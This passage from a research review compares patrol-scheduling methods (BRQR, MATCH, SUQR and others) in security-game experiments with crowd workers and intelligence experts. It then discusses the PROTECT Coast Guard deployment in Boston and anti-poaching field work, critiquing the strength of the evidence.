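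Workers received $1.50 plus 15 cents per point in a small sample of their games. Pita and colleagues removed anyone who did not choose the best gate in two games where it was obvious. Between 25 and 42 people played each of the 100 new games.

MATCH with β = 1 did significantly better than BRQR in 42 of the 100 games and significantly worse in 6. The other 52 showed no significant difference. Chance alone would produce about five significant results in 100 tests at the 5 per cent level, so it clearly doesn't explain MATCH's 42 wins, but it may explain most of BRQR's 6.

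The results also suggest that quantal response lost because people often did not behave as it predicted. In the 83 games where a statistical test rejected the model's predictions, MATCH won 40 times and BRQR 3 times. In the other 17, BRQR won 3 times, MATCH won twice, and 12 games were undecided. Pita and colleagues conclude that even a decent model may not be good enough, but with so many of those 17 games undecided, the evidence doesn't show much either way.

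A badly chosen λ may have caused BRQR's earlier losses to MATCH. But when 41 people played 15 of the games with λ refitted to each, MATCH still did significantly better in eight, and BRQR in none. Pita and colleagues chose the 15 games from those MATCH had won earlier, which favours MATCH, but they refitted λ to choices from the same games, which favours BRQR.

### A better description of the attacker

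Nguyen and colleagues then asked whether the problem was modelling the attacker at all or only the particular model used. They computed schedules using SUQR, a model in which people weigh coverage, reward and penalty separately, and compared them with MATCH's. Their experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games. The first trials used weights already fitted to earlier games and 22 payoff tables, some chosen because the methods differed most on them.

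The table counts significant wins, here and in the trials by Pita and colleagues. MATCH uses β = 1 except where noted.

| First method against second | Players | First wins | No significant difference | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH against BRQR | Turk workers | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| MATCH against BRQR, λ refitted | Turk workers | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| SUQR against MATCH | Turk workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
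| SUQR against improved MATCH | Turk workers | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| SUQR against MATCH | Intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR against MATCH, 24 gates | Turk workers | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| SUQR against MATCH, 24 gates, refitted | Turk workers | 11 | 10 | 1 |

BRQR beat COBRA and the older methods, MATCH then beat BRQR, and a schedule based on SUQR, a different kind of quantal response, beat MATCH. None of these experiments compared SUQR schedules directly with plain BRQR ones, so the evidence that SUQR is better than BRQR comes from two separate comparisons with MATCH and from SUQR's better predictions.

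The fourth row of the table is the most informative. Nguyen and colleagues improved MATCH in two ways. First, they measured the attacker's sacrifice with SUQR's weighted sum instead of expected payoff. Second, they tried 100 values of β between 0 and 5 and kept the one that did best against a simulated SUQR attacker. MATCH with only the first change beat the original in 11 games and lost in 3. Against the version with both changes, SUQR's lead fell to 5 wins and 3 losses.

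Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a better model of what people consider when they choose a target. When both methods use that model, it matters much less whether the defender maximises its average payoff over predicted choices or limits the harm from each of the attacker's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues still prefer the SUQR schedule, partly because searching for the best β is slow in large games.

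### Experts and larger games

Most subjects in these studies were students or crowd workers, who may have little in common with someone planning an attack. Nguyen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, using the same 22 payoff tables and the weights fitted to Mechanical Turk workers' choices.

The experts chose somewhat better than the workers. Their expected payoff was higher in 34 of 44 games, significantly so in nine, while the workers did significantly better in one. But even the experts, who assess threats professionally, were far from perfect. Against them, the SUQR schedule earned the defender more than DOBSS, which plans for a perfect attacker, in all 22 games, and the difference was significant in 19.

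SUQR's lead over MATCH was much smaller with the experts. It had the higher average in 11 of the 22 games, although more of the statistically significant differences favored it. With only 27 players, each test was less likely to detect a difference. Nguyen and colleagues refitted the weights to the experts' choices but could not recruit enough experts to test the new schedule.

A larger game had 24 gates and nine guards. With weights fitted to a smaller game, the SUQR schedule had a higher average than MATCH in 14 of 22 games. Refitting the weights to 388 choices from the larger game raised that number to 18.

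### When players see only five days of patrols

Players in the experiments earlier in this section saw the exact schedule. In *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games* (2011), Pita, Yang and colleagues instead showed players five examples of where the three guards had stood. They combined quantal response with anchoring, so the attacker chooses noisily based on his anchored belief, and tested the resulting method, BRQRA, in games 1 to 4.

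In the first round, 33 people played against schedules from DOBSS, COBRA, BRQR and BRQRA. At least one version of COBRA earned more than DOBSS in each game, but none of the differences was significant. Pita and colleagues then used the players' choices to refit the parameters. Without anchoring, λ fell to 0.12 from the 0.76 estimated for people who could see the schedule. The best-fitting anchoring weight was 0.55.

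The second round had 19 players for two of the games and 18 for the other two. Pita and colleagues report that BRQRA earned more than BRQR in all four games and more than COBRA in three, though again the differences were not statistically significant. They consider this a promising sign for anchoring. However, they tried seven anchoring weights for BRQRA and compared the best results with a single BRQR schedule. Even if all eight schedules were equally good, the best of the seven in each game would beat BRQR in all four games nearly 60% of the time.

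Game 4 shows the risk of a very low fitted λ. Gate 4 offers the attacker a reward of 9, but the schedule for λ = 0.12 covered it only 15 per cent of the time, because such a low λ implies a nearly random attacker. Half of the 18 players attacked that gate, and the defender's average payoff from those attacks was −2.24. The schedule for λ = 0.76 covers the same gate 44 per cent of the time.

The low estimate may reflect what people had seen more than how carefully they chose. A player who responds sensibly to five observations can look erratic when judged against the true schedule. If the model treats this apparent error entirely as carelessness, the defender stops protecting gates that people have good reason to attack.

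### Patrol boats in Boston

The US Coast Guard's patrol-planning system, PROTECT, uses quantal response outside the laboratory. It began scheduling boats in Boston in April 2011 (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012, *PROTECT*). The system groups nearby targets into patrol areas, computes how often boats should follow each route, and draws the day's patrol at random.

The developers could not fit λ to attacks on the port, and Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour suggested allowing for a broad range of values. The developers used a range from 0.5, where the model's attacker chose almost at random, to 4, where he chose almost perfectly. They picked 1.5 because it gave the best average result across that range. In simulations, the schedule built with this value beat both uniform random patrols and DOBSS over the range, and it still beat DOBSS when crews carried out the patrols imprecisely. But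 the simulated attackers followed quantal response, so the simulations tested the choice of λ and not whether quantal response describes real attackers.

The laboratory evidence also applies less directly to Boston than it first appears to, because the port game was zero-sum and Yang and colleagues had left zero-sum games out of their comparison. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's mistakes can only help a defender who uses DOBSS, so the argument for quantal response depends on how much more it lets her gain from those mistakes.

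The Coast Guard's evaluation compared patrols from before and after PROTECT and had a team of mock attackers judge how well they would deter an attack. It could show whether patrols had become less predictable and whether experienced people considered them a stronger deterrent, but it could not measure how many attacks they prevented because there were no attacks to count. It also did not compare PROTECT with another randomised schedule at the same port, so any improvement could have come entirely from randomising patrols rather than from modelling the attacker.

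Boston may have been an easy place to start. According to Defense Media Network, the Coast Guard considered every US port and chose Boston partly for its relatively simple and constrained geography. The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reports that New York adopted the system in early 2012, followed by Los Angeles and Long Beach. The system's spread suggests that crews could work with the schedules and that commanders valued them, but it does not show that the schedules stop attackers.

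### Poachers and the shortage of field data

Wildlife parks should be a better testing ground, because poachers strike often and leave snares behind. Researchers have sent rangers in Uganda and Cambodia to places where a model predicted poaching, and the rangers found snares there. But these trials tested forecasts rather than patrol schedules. To compare BRQR with MATCH in the field, rangers would have to follow the schedule from each method in comparable areas, long enough for poachers to notice and respond.

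Even then the results would be hard to interpret. Rangers find snares only where they look, so a schedule that sends them to the right places may appear to increase poaching. Sinha's 2026 test avoided this problem because it simulated the poachers, using real records only for elephant movements, but for the same reason it added no evidence about how poachers choose.

Data can also be scarce outside the parks. *Beware the Soothsayer*, a study of smuggling networks by Ford, Nguyen and colleagues, objects that earlier behavioural models relied on unrealistically large training sets. This is less of a problem for SUQR, whose first weights came from 33 people. But those people played the same kind of game as the people on whom Nguyen and colleagues later tested the schedule, and an agency guarding an airport has no comparable data on its attackers.

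### What a gate on a screen can represent

The players in these experiments risked only cents. Such small stakes could make people careless, which would favour methods that allow for mistakes. The experts still made many mistakes, but they too were choosing gates in a game.

The larger problem is probably that participants saw the numbers on a screen, while a real attacker has to estimate how often guards visit a terminal and decide for himself what a successful attack would be worth. If SUQR did well because it describes how people skim a row of figures, it might lose more of its advantage outside the laboratory than MATCH would.

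Results vary a good deal between groups of players, even on the same kind of screen. In game 1, Pita and colleagues report an average of −0.29 for BRQR with 36 players. The choices that Yang and colleagues published from 86 players, for what appears to be the same schedule, give an average of 0.21. This half-point difference is as large as many of the gaps between methods.

Attackers may also differ from one another. Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues (2016) note that earlier research had found distinct groups among human adversaries. The experiments measured the defender's average payoff over everyone who played, which is the right measure if her next attacker is like a participant picked at random. If he is more likely to come from one particular group, a schedule that does well on average may do badly against him.

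Milind Tambe, whose group was then at the University of Southern California, co-authored all the comparisons in this section. In each main trial the newest method won: COBRA over DOBSS in 2010, then BRQR over COBRA, MATCH over BRQR and SUQR over MATCH. Researchers naturally publish methods that improve on the last one. The group deserves credit for overturning its own results, but the same people designed the methods, chose the games and set the rivals' parameters. In an outside trial, Karwowski and colleagues found no significant gain from planning for anchoring.

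Newer work has added little to this evidence. Rahman and colleagues (2026), who used only simulated attackers, defend quantal response as a coarse approximation with long support in psychology. That fairly describes its record in other fields, but quantal response predicted people's choices poorly in the trials that compared it with MATCH. Monotonic maximin, minimax regret and the interval methods were not tested in any of the trials with people described here, so their advantages remain theoretical.
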